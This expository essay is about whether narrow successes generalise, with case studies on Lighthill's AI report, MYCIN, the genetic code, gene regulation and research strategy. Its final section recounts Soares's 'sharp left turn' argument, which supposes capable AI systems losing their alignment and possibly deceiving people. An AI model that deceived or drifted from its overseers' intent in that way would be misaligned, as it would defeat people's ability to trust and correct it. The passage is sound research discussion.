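The usual remedy is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for deciding where to look. The computer scientist Roger Needham gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh via London. If a heuristic leaves only two of the ten options at each step, a ten-step search has 1,024 sequences instead of ten billion. But a heuristic can discard the right answer, and small risks at each step add up over a long search, as they do for word choices in a long sentence.

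### Lighthill's report and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) wrote that one general cause of the field's disappointments was the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He found that programs worked when their designers put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, as with DENDRAL, which inferred molecular structure from mass spectrometer readings. He thought general-purpose programs were as remote as ever.

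Lighthill praised Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU at length and thought it had given the psychology of language a new direction. But a large computer with sophisticated software was barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. He wrote that extending the methods to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

The council published Lighthill's survey with replies from four scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic AI research. He answered that researchers had known about it for years and had developed heuristics because of it. He argued that individual heuristics might be narrow, but the methods for combining them were general, and nobody could yet know how large a body of knowledge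 those methods would handle. He added that SHRDLU drew on a decade of other people's work, including programming languages that were useful well beyond blocks. Such work can be reusable even if SHRDLU's own method never extended beyond blocks.

Needham mostly sided with Lighthill. He doubted that there were many general principles for using heuristics, but he mentioned one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. If a heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal, their search method will find a shortest route. Programmers still use that method, now called A*, to plan routes.

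John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, replied separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He too said that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning, though he admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. He also complained that much AI work suffered from "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers get a computer to do something new and report only that it did. Unless they explain how the program works, a reader cannot judge whether the method will work on anything else.

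McCarthy and Sutherland were right that the formula rules out only searches that check every possibility. To predict that a program with heuristics would fail, Lighthill needed evidence that good heuristics would not be found for larger subjects. His survey of past programs was some evidence of this, and his pessimism about the methods of 1972 proved fairly accurate. But he was too pessimistic about particular tasks. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading millions of handwritten cheques a day for American banks.

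Computer chess progressed more slowly than the optimists predicted, though its eventual success supports their view a little. Lighthill found it discouraging that the best programs played like county club players after 25 years of work. McCarthy had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and lost. The programs eventually reached championship level, mostly through faster and more selective search.

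According to an overview published with the online copy, the report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN was the kind of work Lighthill approved of, since it relied on detailed knowledge of one subject. Such programs became known as *expert systems*. MYCIN contained several hundred rules that its designers had written with specialists in infectious disease. According to one rule, if an organism turns purple under a standard stain, is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

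The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test whether the organism was a streptococcus, it searched for rules with that conclusion and then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or the doctor's answers.

The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape but gives the chains a certainty of only 0.8. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values and multiplies it by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a value of 0.4, the program combines two positive values $x$ and $y$ like this:

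$$x + y(1 - x) = 0.56 + 0.4 \times 0.44 \approx 0.74$$

The second rule removes 40% of the remaining doubt. This is reasonable if the rules draw on separate evidence, but it counts the same evidence twice if both depend on the same fact. The designers could avoid this by putting related findings into a single rule, as long as someone could keep track of how the rules overlapped.

### A blinded test

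MYCIN's designers first built the program for blood infections, then extended it to the harder problem of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested this extension in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

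MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a student) prescribed treatment for ten cases from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

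| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5%, mean 55.5% | 3–5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
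| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN did about as well as specialists on these cases. Its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that it was better. The test avoided the usual weaknesses of a demonstration, because an outsider chose the cases and the judges had no reason to favour the program. In the three cases where MYCIN lacked approval from most judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges wanted two drugs.

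This counts against the claim in the Dreyfus brothers' essay *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that the approach could not even produce expert systems as good as experts. But the test covered choosing drugs from a summary, after doctors had examined the patient and written down the findings. It did not cover noticing that a patient looked ill in an unusual way, or deciding which findings belonged in the summary.

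### Why hospitals did not adopt it

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described MYCIN as running in a research setting and said that routine use would require further evaluation. It never went into routine use, partly for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. A doctor had to answer a long series of questions at a terminal, as the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* illustrates. The program ran on a research computer with no link to hospital records, and someone had to keep its rules up to date. Yu and colleagues listed cost, legal implications and whether doctors would accept the program among the open questions.

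These obstacles don't support the sceptical argument about narrow successes, because a program that knew all of medicine would have faced most of them too in 1979. A related program, PUFF, shows how much they mattered. Stanford researchers built it by removing the medical rules from MYCIN and reusing the remaining software to interpret breathing tests. A San Francisco hospital used a version of PUFF routinely. The measurements came from laboratory equipment, the program wrote a draft report, and a doctor checked and signed it.

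MYCIN was *brittle*, meaning that it tended to fail abruptly just outside the subject its rules covered. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gives the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestine. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient could die of the diarrhoea first. MYCIN could not predict this because it had no way to represent how an illness unfolds over time. It could still be useful as an adviser because a doctor would know to replace the lost fluids.

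The designers could have added a rule about fluids. The extension from blood infections to meningitis shows that new rules could widen the program's scope, but that someone had to write them for each new area. INTERNIST-I, a program that used a different scoring method, had a much wider scope. After more than ten years of work at the University of Pittsburgh, it covered about 500 diseases across internal medicine. In 1982 Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers tried it on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. It found 25 of them, while the doctors who had treated the patients found 28 and the experts who discussed the cases in print found 35.

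So hand-coded medical knowledge did extend a long way. Miller and colleagues still judged the program too unreliable for clinical use, partly because it could not reason about anatomy or the order of events. These were technical faults that different laws or cheaper computers would not have fixed.

### The same tasks for language models

Current language models can work out what "the one I told you to pick up" refers to in conversations about almost anything, without being given a list of objects first. Planning in a block world was harder for them until recently. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, compared with about 63% for the best model without its extended reasoning. Its score fell to about 53% when they gave the actions unrelated names but kept the logic the same, and to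 about 24% on puzzles that took at least 20 steps. These figures are evidence that success depended on familiar wording and short plans in 2024, but newer models are considerably stronger.

Language models also give medical advice far outside MYCIN's subject. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested three models from 2024 on written descriptions of ten medical situations. Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who described the same situations to the models in their own words identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. People using the models often left out important details or missed a correct suggestion. MYCIN's evaluation avoided this problem because doctors had already collected the facts.

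## Two results from one bacterium: the genetic code and gene regulation

Unlike a simulated table of blocks, which contains only what a programmer puts there, a bacterium shares ancestors with every other living thing. In 1961, biologists published two results from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One identified the first entry in the genetic code, which relates genes to proteins and turned out to be almost the same in all living things. The other explained how the bacterium switches genes on and off, and this explanation holds only in part for animals and plants. Since both results came from the same organism, the choice of organism cannot explain why one held so much more widely.

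### A protein made of one amino acid

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies the order of the amino acids in a chain. The cell copies the gene into *messenger RNA*, a strand made from four chemical bases called U, C, A and G. A structure called a ribosome then moves along the strand and joins the amino acids in the specified order. The genetic code is the list of which bases stand for which amino acid, and in 1960 nobody knew any of its entries.

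Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found the first result at the US National Institutes of Health. Their paper *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli...* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) describes how they ground up the bacteria and spun out the debris. They added an enzyme that destroys DNA and let the extract run until it had almost stopped making protein from the bacterium's own messages. The extract could still build proteins, but it had almost no instructions left. They then supplied artificial RNA and a radioactive amino acid. If the extract built that amino acid into protein, the protein would be radioactive.

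With radioactive phenylalanine, one of the twenty amino acids, they got these readings:

| RNA added | Counts per minute per milligram of protein |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Only U | 39,800 |
| Only A | 50 |
| Only C | 38 |
| Only U, mixed with only A | 60 |

The mixture failed because strands of U and A wind around each other, and the extract could not translate them in that form. U-only RNA had little effect on the 17 other amino acids that Nirenberg and Matthaei tested. The product also behaved like a pure chain of phenylalanine in many solvents. They concluded that one or more U's stand for phenylalanine, but said they did not yet know how many.

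They were lucky to have chosen U. In his personal history, *Deciphering the genetic code* (2004), Nirenberg recalls that two other laboratories had tried the same idea with A-only RNA and found nothing. A-only RNA produces chains of lysine, which are not collected by the acid everyone used to collect protein, so the other groups had probably made the right product and thrown it away. Failure on a narrow case is informative only if the test could have detected a success.

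Single bases could specify only 4 amino acids and pairs only 16, so a code for 20 needs groups of at least three bases. Groups of three give $4^3 = 64$ combinations. Har Gobind Khorana's group confirmed by chemical means that the groups are triplets. They made RNA with the repeating sequence UCUCUC, which is UCU, CUC, UCU and so on when read in threes. It produced a chain of alternating serine and leucine. Reading in twos would have produced only one amino acid, because every pair would have been the same.

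Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a faster way to fill in the table. In the cell, a small molecule called *transfer RNA* carries each amino acid to the ribosome and pairs with the matching triplet there. Nirenberg and Leder mixed ribosomes with a single triplet and with transfer RNA carrying a radioactive amino acid, then poured the mixture through a filter that caught the ribosomes and anything attached to them. If the filter was radioactive, the triplet coded for that amino acid. According to Chemistry World's *Understanding how chemistry links RNA triplets to the properties of amino acids*, Nirenberg's group had worked out 54 of the 64 triplets by mid-1965, and the last one was worked out in 1967. Three of the triplets are stop signals, which end the chain.

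### Checking the code in other species

There was already a hint of generality in 1961. When Nirenberg and Matthaei added yeast RNA to the bacterial extract, the reading rose from 42 to 430. RNA from a tobacco virus raised it to 872, while the bacterium's own ribosomal RNA raised it only to 75. So the bacterial machinery could translate foreign RNA, although these readings did not show that it did so correctly.

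Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, described a better test in a 1966 lecture, published as *The genetic code* (Crick, 1967). It used 36 abnormal human haemoglobins, the proteins that carry oxygen in blood, each with one wrong amino acid. Most mutations change a single base, so if people use the same code as *E. coli*, a single base change should be able to produce each substitution according to the bacterial table. In sickle-cell disease, for example, valine replaces glutamic acid. The table lists GAA and GAG for glutamic acid, and GUA and GUG among the triplets for valine, so changing the middle A to U is enough. Replacing glutamic acid with arginine would have needed at least two changes.

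All 36 substitutions fitted. Crick estimated that about half would fit if the changes were random, which would make the chance of all 36 fitting $0.5^{36}$, or about one in 70 billion. The real figure would differ somewhat because these haemoglobins were not a random sample. Doctors had found most of them by their altered electric charge. The test also checked only the table entries that the mutations involved. But nobody had used human blood to work out the table, and the agreement would be very hard to explain if the human code were substantially different.

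Richard Marshall, Thomas Caskey and Nirenberg published a direct comparison in 1967. They repeated the filter test with transfer RNA from the clawed frog *Xenopus* and from guinea pig liver (hamster liver, in Nirenberg's later recollection). The triplets had almost the same meanings as in the bacterium. Some of the triplets that share an amino acid bound more strongly in one species than in another, which affects how readily a cell uses a triplet but doesn't change the amino acid it stands for.

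Exceptions to the standard code turned up later. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a few genes of their own. An encyclopaedia article, *Codon tables*, lists four triplets that mammalian mitochondria read differently. One of them, UGA, is normally a stop signal but stands for tryptophan there. In some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, two other stop signals stand for glutamine. In 2021, Yekaterina Shulgina and Sean Eddy searched more than 250,000 genomes of bacteria and similar microbes and found the first bacteria in which a triplet had switched from one amino acid to another.

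Nirenberg called such variants "dialects", which is a fair description, since even in mammalian mitochondria the *E. coli* table is right for 60 of the 64 triplets.

### A switch for milk sugar

The work on gene regulation began with a puzzle about how bacteria grow on two sugars, which *Diauxic Inhibition*, a historical article, traces to Jacques Monod's early studies in Paris. Given glucose and lactose (milk sugar), *E. coli* uses up the glucose, stops growing for a while, and then starts again on the lactose. During the pause, it begins to make large amounts of the enzyme it needs to split lactose.

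François Jacob and Monod explained how in 1961. Three genes for using lactose lie side by side, and the cell copies them together into one messenger. A short site called the *operator* lies next to them. A separate regulator gene produces a *repressor*, which attaches to the operator and stops the cell from copying the three genes. When lactose enters the cell, a substance made from it attaches to the repressor, which comes off the DNA. The cell then makes the enzymes until the lactose runs out. Jacob and Monod called a group of genes under one operator an *operon*. The switch keeps the cell from making enzymes it doesn't need and can raise the amount of enzyme about a thousandfold.

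Their evidence came from mutants that made the enzyme all the time. They used bacterial mating to give these mutants a second, normal copy of the whole region. In some mutants, this restored control over both copies of the genes, as expected if the mutants lacked a working repressor and the new copy supplied one that could move around the cell. In others, the faulty copy stayed on, as expected with a damaged operator, which affects only the genes attached to it. The experiment distinguished the repressor from its target years before anyone had isolated either.

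The model needed corrections even for lactose. Jacob and Monod at first thought the repressor was probably RNA, but in 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it and showed that it was a protein. Biologists later found that removing the repressor is not enough to switch the genes fully on, because the genes also need an activator, a protein that helps the cell start copying them and works only when glucose is scarce.

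The same research programme in one bacterium also produced a claim that held almost everywhere, unlike the more local one about switches. *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* recounts that Jacob and Monod also proposed that a short-lived copy of the gene, which they called messenger RNA, carries its information to the ribosome. Animals and plants have messenger RNA too, though theirs usually lasts for hours rather than minutes.

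### How animals and plants control genes

Mammals also digest lactose, but they do not control the gene with an operon. In most mammals, the intestine makes the enzyme lactase in infancy and gradually stops after weaning, whether or not the animal keeps drinking milk. Many human adults keep making it because of a change to a single base about 14,000 bases away from the lactase gene, inside a neighbouring gene unrelated to milk.

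The change affects an *enhancer*, a stretch of DNA that binds activating proteins and increases the copying of a gene some distance away. The DNA between the enhancer and the gene can loop, bringing them together. Some enhancers are much farther away. In people, one lies nearly a million bases from the limb-development gene it controls, and a one-base change in that enhancer can cause extra fingers.

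Animals and plants also wind their DNA around proteins called histones to form *chromatin*. Where the packing is tight, the copying machinery cannot easily reach the genes. In *E. coli*, a gene with no repressor is usually available for copying, but in an animal such a gene may stay silent until several proteins have loosened the chromatin around it. Cells can pass the packing on when they divide, which helps the descendants of a liver cell remain liver cells.

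*Splicing* adds another stage of control. In 1977, two research groups discovered that animal cells cut sections out of the RNA copy and join the rest before a ribosome translates it. By joining different pieces, a cell can make several proteins from one gene. The fruit fly gene *Dscam* could in principle yield 38,016 different proteins. A model that treats a gene as either on or off cannot represent which of its proteins a cell makes.

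A larger genome also makes it harder for a repressor to find its operator among all the other sequences in the cell. A particular run of 12 bases occurs by chance about once in every 17 million ($4^{12}$) positions. *E. coli* has 4.6 million positions, so a protein that recognises 12 exact bases will usually find only the right one. The human genome has about 3.1 billion, so the same run would occur about 185 times. Zeba Wunderlich and Leonid Mirny reported in 2009 that regulatory proteins in animals, plants and fungi are typically even less selective, with targets about as distinctive as six exact bases, which would occur about 750,000 times in the human genome. One such protein cannot pick out a single gene, so cells rely on combinations of proteins whose targets lie close together.

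Much of what Jacob and Monod proposed also applies to animals. Some genes exist to control others, and they do it through proteins that attach to particular stretches of DNA. In 1961 they also proposed circuits in which two genes each shut the other off, so that a cell would settle into one of two states. They suggested that cells in a developing animal might specialise this way, and biologists later found pairs of regulators that suppress each other in developing blood cells.

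The bacterial parts also work in a mouse. In 2001, Carolyn Cronin, Wendy Gluba and Heidi Scrable inserted lac operators into a pigment gene and gave it to albino mice. Mice that also made the bacterial repressor stayed white until the researchers put a lactose-like chemical in their water, which turned their coats brown. Researchers have used similar bacterial switches for decades to turn genes on and off in animals. Such work reuses the bacterial result rather than extending it, since it does not explain how a mouse normally controls its genes.

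### What is true of the elephant

Monod is famous for the remark "Anything found to be true of E. coli must also be true of elephants." Its origin is uncertain. Leake, in *Emerging Biophysics Techniques*, dates it to 1954, citing a much later essay. Pallen (2012), in *Escherichia Coli*, gives a French version and dates it to December 1972. Monod may have said it more than once. The Dutch microbiologist Albert Jan Kluyver had already expressed the idea in 1926, writing that everything was the same from the elephant to a bacterium that makes butyric acid.

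What Monod's remark is evidence of depends on when he made it. Zimmer explains in *Microcosm in the Boston Globe* that Monod meant the rules of DNA and proteins that all species share. If he said it in 1972, he was summarising results such as the frog and guinea pig comparison. If he said it in 1954, he was making an untested prediction, because nobody had yet read any of the code or described an operon.

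Taken literally, the remark is false even within *E. coli*. In 2002 Rodney Welch and colleagues compared three strains and found that only about 39% of their combined set of proteins occurred in all three. Leake replies that findings from *E. coli* are only sometimes true of other bacteria. For example, *Salmonella*, a close relative, generally lacks the lactose operon.

Zimmer makes the opposite case with ageing. Experiments showed that *E. coli* cells decline with age as animals do, although biologists used to think the bacterium did not grow old. Since examples on both sides are easy to find, it is more useful to ask which findings about a bacterium should apply to an elephant, and whether anyone could have known this in advance.

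### Why the code hardly changed

*The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) gives the best-known reason for expecting the code to be universal. Crick argued that a change to the code would alter so many proteins at once that it would kill the organism or put it at a severe disadvantage.

A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose a protein has 300 amino acids and uses the 61 triplets that stand for amino acids equally often. The chance that it never uses a particular triplet is

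$$\left(\tfrac{60}{61}\right)^{300} \approx 0.007$$

Changing the meaning of that triplet would therefore alter more than 99% of the roughly 4,300 proteins in *E. coli*. A mutation in the lactose operator directly affects the copying of only three genes. The lactose switch can therefore evolve by natural selection without disturbing the rest of the cell, but the genetic code can hardly ever change this way.

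This explains why the code stays the same within a line of descent. To explain why all lines share one code, Crick had to add that all life descends from a single interbreeding population that already used it. American Scientist's *Ode to the Code* puts the number of possible codes at $10^{83}$, so separate origins would be very unlikely to produce the same one by chance. The main alternative was that each amino acid has a chemical affinity for its own triplets, which would produce the same code everywhere even without shared ancestors. Crick thought the evidence was against this as a complete explanation. Koonin (2017) wrote in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* that Crick's account can still be considered the default because it requires no such affinity.

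Other biologists had made a version of the argument before the evidence was available. Jungck (2023) quotes a 1963 paper in which Ralph Hinegardner and Joseph Engelberg reasoned that a code, once established, would not change. Researchers did not yet know the order of the bases in most triplets, and the frog and guinea pig comparison came four years later.

The exceptions show that the argument was slightly too strong, but they mostly occur where it is weakest. If a triplet makes up only one in a thousand of those in use, about 74% of 300-unit proteins will not contain it, so changing its meaning would alter only about a quarter of them. Human mitochondria make only 13 proteins from their own genes. A triplet can disappear from such a small set and then acquire a new meaning without harming anything. Changing a stop signal is also less disruptive than it sounds, because each gene normally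 contains only one.

Engineers have since tested the argument by changing the code. In 2019, Jason Chin's group in Cambridge removed three of the 64 triplets from *E. coli* by replacing them with synonyms at 18,214 places in the genome. The bacteria survived but grew more slowly, and two years later the group reassigned the freed triplets to artificial amino acids. Crick had allowed for this when he wrote that a change would be harmful unless many simultaneous mutations corrected the mistakes.

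He also acknowledged limits to the argument, writing that universality was "very far from being proved" and was probably untrue of the signals that start a protein. He was right about the starting mechanism, which differs considerably between bacteria and animals. In his 1966 lecture, he called the control of genes the major unsolved problem, five years after Jacob and Monod published their model.

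### Model organisms

Biologists call species such as *E. coli*, the fruit fly and the mouse *model organisms*. In *What's So Special About Model Organisms?* (2011), the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli distinguish a model organism's *representational target* from its *representational scope*. The target is the phenomenon that researchers use the organism to study, such as how cells read genes. The scope is the range of other organisms to which they can apply the results. A species can have different scopes for different targets. *E. coli* has a very wide scope for the genetic code and a narrow one for gene regulation.

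Researchers pick model organisms largely for convenience. *E. coli* is cheap, harmless in most strains, and can divide every twenty minutes. The biologist Jessica Bolker warned in 1995 that such practical criteria produce a biased sample of species, for example one that favours rapid development. This is the earlier worry about easy cases, and whether it applies depends on the problem being studied. Fast growth and a small genome don't affect which amino acid UUU stands for, but they matter a great deal for gene regulation. A single-celled organism doesn't need to silence different genes in different tissues, and in a compact genome one protein can find its operator unaided.

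Bacteria and elephants share ancestors whatever feature someone studies, so shared ancestry alone does not show that a mechanism found in one exists in the other. There must also be reason to think that the common ancestor had the mechanism and that its descendants kept it. Crick's argument provided that reason for the genetic code. No comparable argument existed for the lactose switch, and the obvious differences between a bacterium and an animal were reasons to doubt that it would explain gene control in general.

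Bayes' rule shows how much such a reason matters. In the earlier example, the prior probability that a result extends was 0.2, and a success on an easy case raised it only to 0.25. If an independent argument has already put the prior at 0.9, the same success raises it to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.07), or about 0.92. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the argument about the mechanism rather than from the experiment, so a mistake in the argument would remove most of it. This is why it was worth testing the code in frogs and guinea pigs even though Crick and others had good reasons to expect the result.

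## Choosing a sub-problem before the main difficulty is solved

Crick had a reason to expect a single genetic code before anyone had compared many species. People choosing a sub-problem need a similar reason, even earlier, to expect their solution to be useful, because it may not fit whatever eventually solves the rest of the problem. In *so you want to make marginal progress*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Wentworth (2025) argued that without such a reason a small contribution will most likely be worthless. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but he stated the argument in general terms.

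### A drive to Los Angeles

In Wentworth's example, seven friends without online maps plan a drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles. Alice works on the main question, which road to take for most of the way, and eventually chooses Interstate 5, the inland motorway. The others try to help before she has decided.

One friend plans the stretch from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, near the coast. Another finds a petrol station about halfway, in Paso Robles. A third starts from the car park and looks for roads that head south. All this work is useless once Alice chooses Interstate 5, because it misses all three towns and the quickest way to reach it is to drive east first. A fourth friend works backwards from the hotel, looking for roads that head north and a little west, and comes closer but also fails.

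Two friends do better. One buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The other notices that the mountains just north of Los Angeles have only a couple of easy passes, one on Interstate 5 and one near the coast. She plans a route to the hotel from each pass, so one of them is ready when Alice decides.

Her work stayed useful because the mountains leave few ways through, and almost any road Alice might choose would use one of them. She could see this on the map before Alice had decided anything. Closeness to the destination doesn't explain the result, since the route of the friend who worked backwards also ended at the hotel. The friend who planned two routes did extra work out of caution, as the group used only one.

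A *bottleneck* is the sub-problem that accounts for most of the difficulty of the whole. Wentworth points out that a solution to the bottleneck doesn't have to fit well with the other parts, because redoing those takes less work than solving the bottleneck again. Nobody will redo the other parts to fit a minor one, so its solution has to work with many possible solutions to the bottleneck, and the person working on it usually doesn't know what those are. He concludes that a modest contribution is in this respect harder to make than a central one, and that if it doesn't fit, it "will not be small; it will be completely worthless".

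In translation, the German service's printed lists of technical terms were useful to any translator, but Garvin's 1954 codes were useful only with his own rules.

### Fields that advance in small steps

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that many fields have no single central hard problem. In these fields, he argued, most of the work goes into making small components slightly better, and the components combine easily. His main example was making AI systems more capable with current methods, and he also listed medicine, mechanical engineering, education and computer chess.

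If components are independent, their gains multiply. Suppose ten groups each make a different part of AI training 10% more efficient. Together they make it $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times as efficient, and each group can work without knowing what the others are doing. The driving example is different because a better route through Monterey doesn't help a driver who takes Interstate 5.

Wentworth answered that such fields once had hard central problems, but people have already solved them, so only small pieces remain. If a field's current methods cannot solve a problem, he counts it as a new central problem and expects improvements to those methods to contribute little to a solution.

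This answer is difficult to test because a defender can say of any field that advances in small steps that its central problem must already have been solved. The claim would be more informative if someone named a field's central problem in advance and then checked whether small contributions made before it was solved had lasted.

A mechanical engineer in the same discussion described how a field can change from one condition to the other. When he worked on new products such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck was finding out the requirements, such as which surgical tools the robot had to support. If the requirements were wrong, even the best design would be wrong. Robotics as a whole seemed to him more like a collection of small advances, but he thought one or a few large obstacles held it back in any period of about five years. He suggested that these were once gearboxes, then perhaps processor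 delays or motor power, and are now machine vision and batteries. Each is a major obstacle until it becomes good enough, and after that engineers only refine it.

If he is right, Greenblatt and Wentworth may be describing the same fields at different times. Someone choosing a sub-problem then has to judge whether the current obstacle has been overcome. This is easier to judge for gearboxes than for a problem nobody has stated clearly yet.

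### Betting on one road

A commenter called Ruby objected that the friends need not wait for Alice or limit themselves to work that suits every road. If someone thinks there is a 65% chance that Alice will choose Interstate 5, preparing for it is a reasonable bet.

Let $p$ be the probability that the group takes a particular road, $V$ the value of preparing for that road if they do, and $R$ the value of work that is useful on any road. The bet is better on average when

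$$pV > R, \quad \text{or} \quad V > \frac{R}{p}$$

If the specific work has a 65% chance of fitting the eventual solution ($p = 0.65$), it needs to be only about 1.5 times as valuable as the general work to be worth choosing, but at $p = 0.05$ it needs to be 20 times as valuable. Specific work is often more valuable than general work when it fits.

Wentworth agreed with Ruby. He said the difficult case is when people have no idea what the main routes are and the number of possibilities is huge. Nobody can then confidently estimate $p$ for a particular route, although it is probably small.

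Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that work can be a poor bet for an individual and still be worthwhile for a group. If twenty people each map a different road and the group drives one of them, nineteen have wasted their effort but the group has its directions. Wentworth replied that people can often tell beforehand which work will be useless, and that the belief that all research has value looked to him like wishful thinking. Sotala's argument also works only if someone maps the right road. If all twenty choose roads near the coast because those are easier to map, the group may have no directions when it needs to drive inland.

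The parable also leaves out what people learn from failure, since Alice's choice does not depend on anything her friends discover. One reader suggested that research is more like using a map that shows roads but not where they join, so people have to drive down each road to find out. Someone who reaches a dead end saves the others the trip, as the US Air Force did when its enormous dictionary did not solve the problem of choosing between a word's meanings.

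### Findings that do not accumulate

Small results can also fail to add up to an understanding of the whole, even when each one is correct. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI and also a researcher of human problem solving, made this complaint about experimental psychology in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), a commentary on the papers at a symposium. He admired the papers, but doubted that even 300 more of the same quality would produce a science of the mind.

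Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions, such as whether people search their memory for several items at once or one at a time. Psychologists behaved as if they were playing twenty questions, trying to settle one point with each experiment before moving on to the next, but he found that the questions were never really settled. For example, when people hear different words in each ear, they can more easily report all the words from one ear and then the other than report them in pairs. Psychologists first explained this by the time it takes to switch attention between ears. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers later, a new article attributed it to how long each word had to stay in memory, and Newell was confident that this would not settle the question either.

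He thought one cause was that people can do the same task by different methods, and averaging their results can produce a pattern that fits nobody. Suppose ten people each learn a word suddenly, one on the first trial, one on the second, and so on. The average score rises by ten percentage points per trial, as if each person had learned gradually. The other cause was that researchers carried only a rough summary of each experiment into the next, so nothing forced the results to be consistent. He thought researchers lacked an account of how the mind decides which operation to perform next.

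Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, instead of drawing diagrams with unexplained boxes. They could pick one complex task, such as chess, and design all their studies to explain it. Or they could keep their many small tasks but require a single program to perform them all.

In his thesis on mental arithmetic, Donald Dansereau built a model of how people solve problems like 17 × 638. The model needed at least half a dozen quantities, such as the time to move a number into memory. He measured them in separate small experiments rather than adjusting them until the model's predictions matched the data. Each experiment was narrow, but he chose it because the larger model needed the result.

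This suggests that, before the main difficulty is solved, researchers can choose sub-problems by drafting a solution to the whole and working on the parts it requires. But the draft may be wrong. If people multiply in some other way, Dansereau's measurements might be of no use in the correct model.

Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, wrote six years later that there was a way to win the game. Newell spent much of the 1980s on Soar, a single program meant to perform many kinds of task. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues adapted a language model to data from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models in almost all of the experiments. This is close to Newell's single program, but he wanted to know which method people used as well as what they chose, and predicting their choices does not reveal the method.

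Newell thought that results accumulated in AI, unlike in psychology, and gave Winograd's SHRDLU as an example. But SHRDLU's method did not extend far beyond toy blocks, which suggests that researchers can misjudge whether results in their own field are accumulating.

### The dispute in AI alignment

At the end of his post, Wentworth admits that he has alignment in mind. Greenblatt doubts that alignment will need new basic methods before AI systems can take over the research. Wentworth thinks it will need them before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so solutions tied to current methods will mostly be useless. He also doubts that people can safely leave the rest to AI, because people may be unable to recognise research that looks good but will not carry over.

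In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint about specific research plans. He expected that AI systems would at some point become capable in many areas at once, far beyond anything in their training, but that whatever had kept them aligned would not carry over. He called this the *sharp left turn*. He compared it to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough.

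Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals and concluded that most did not address this problem. One was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any goal through such a change, and that truthfulness is harder to specify than most goals. Another proposal, to divide AI into separate narrow services, seemed to him an attempt to avoid the problem.

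His exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman concerned a very narrow sub-problem in their work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In the training pictures for one of their tests, facial expressions always matched words written on the image, so a classifier could learn to use either. The classifier was then given pictures where they didn't match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and had to detect that its training allowed two interpretations. Armstrong argued that practical experiments like this would produce theoretical insights, and said they already had. Gorman added that researchers have to scale alignment down to something they can study now.

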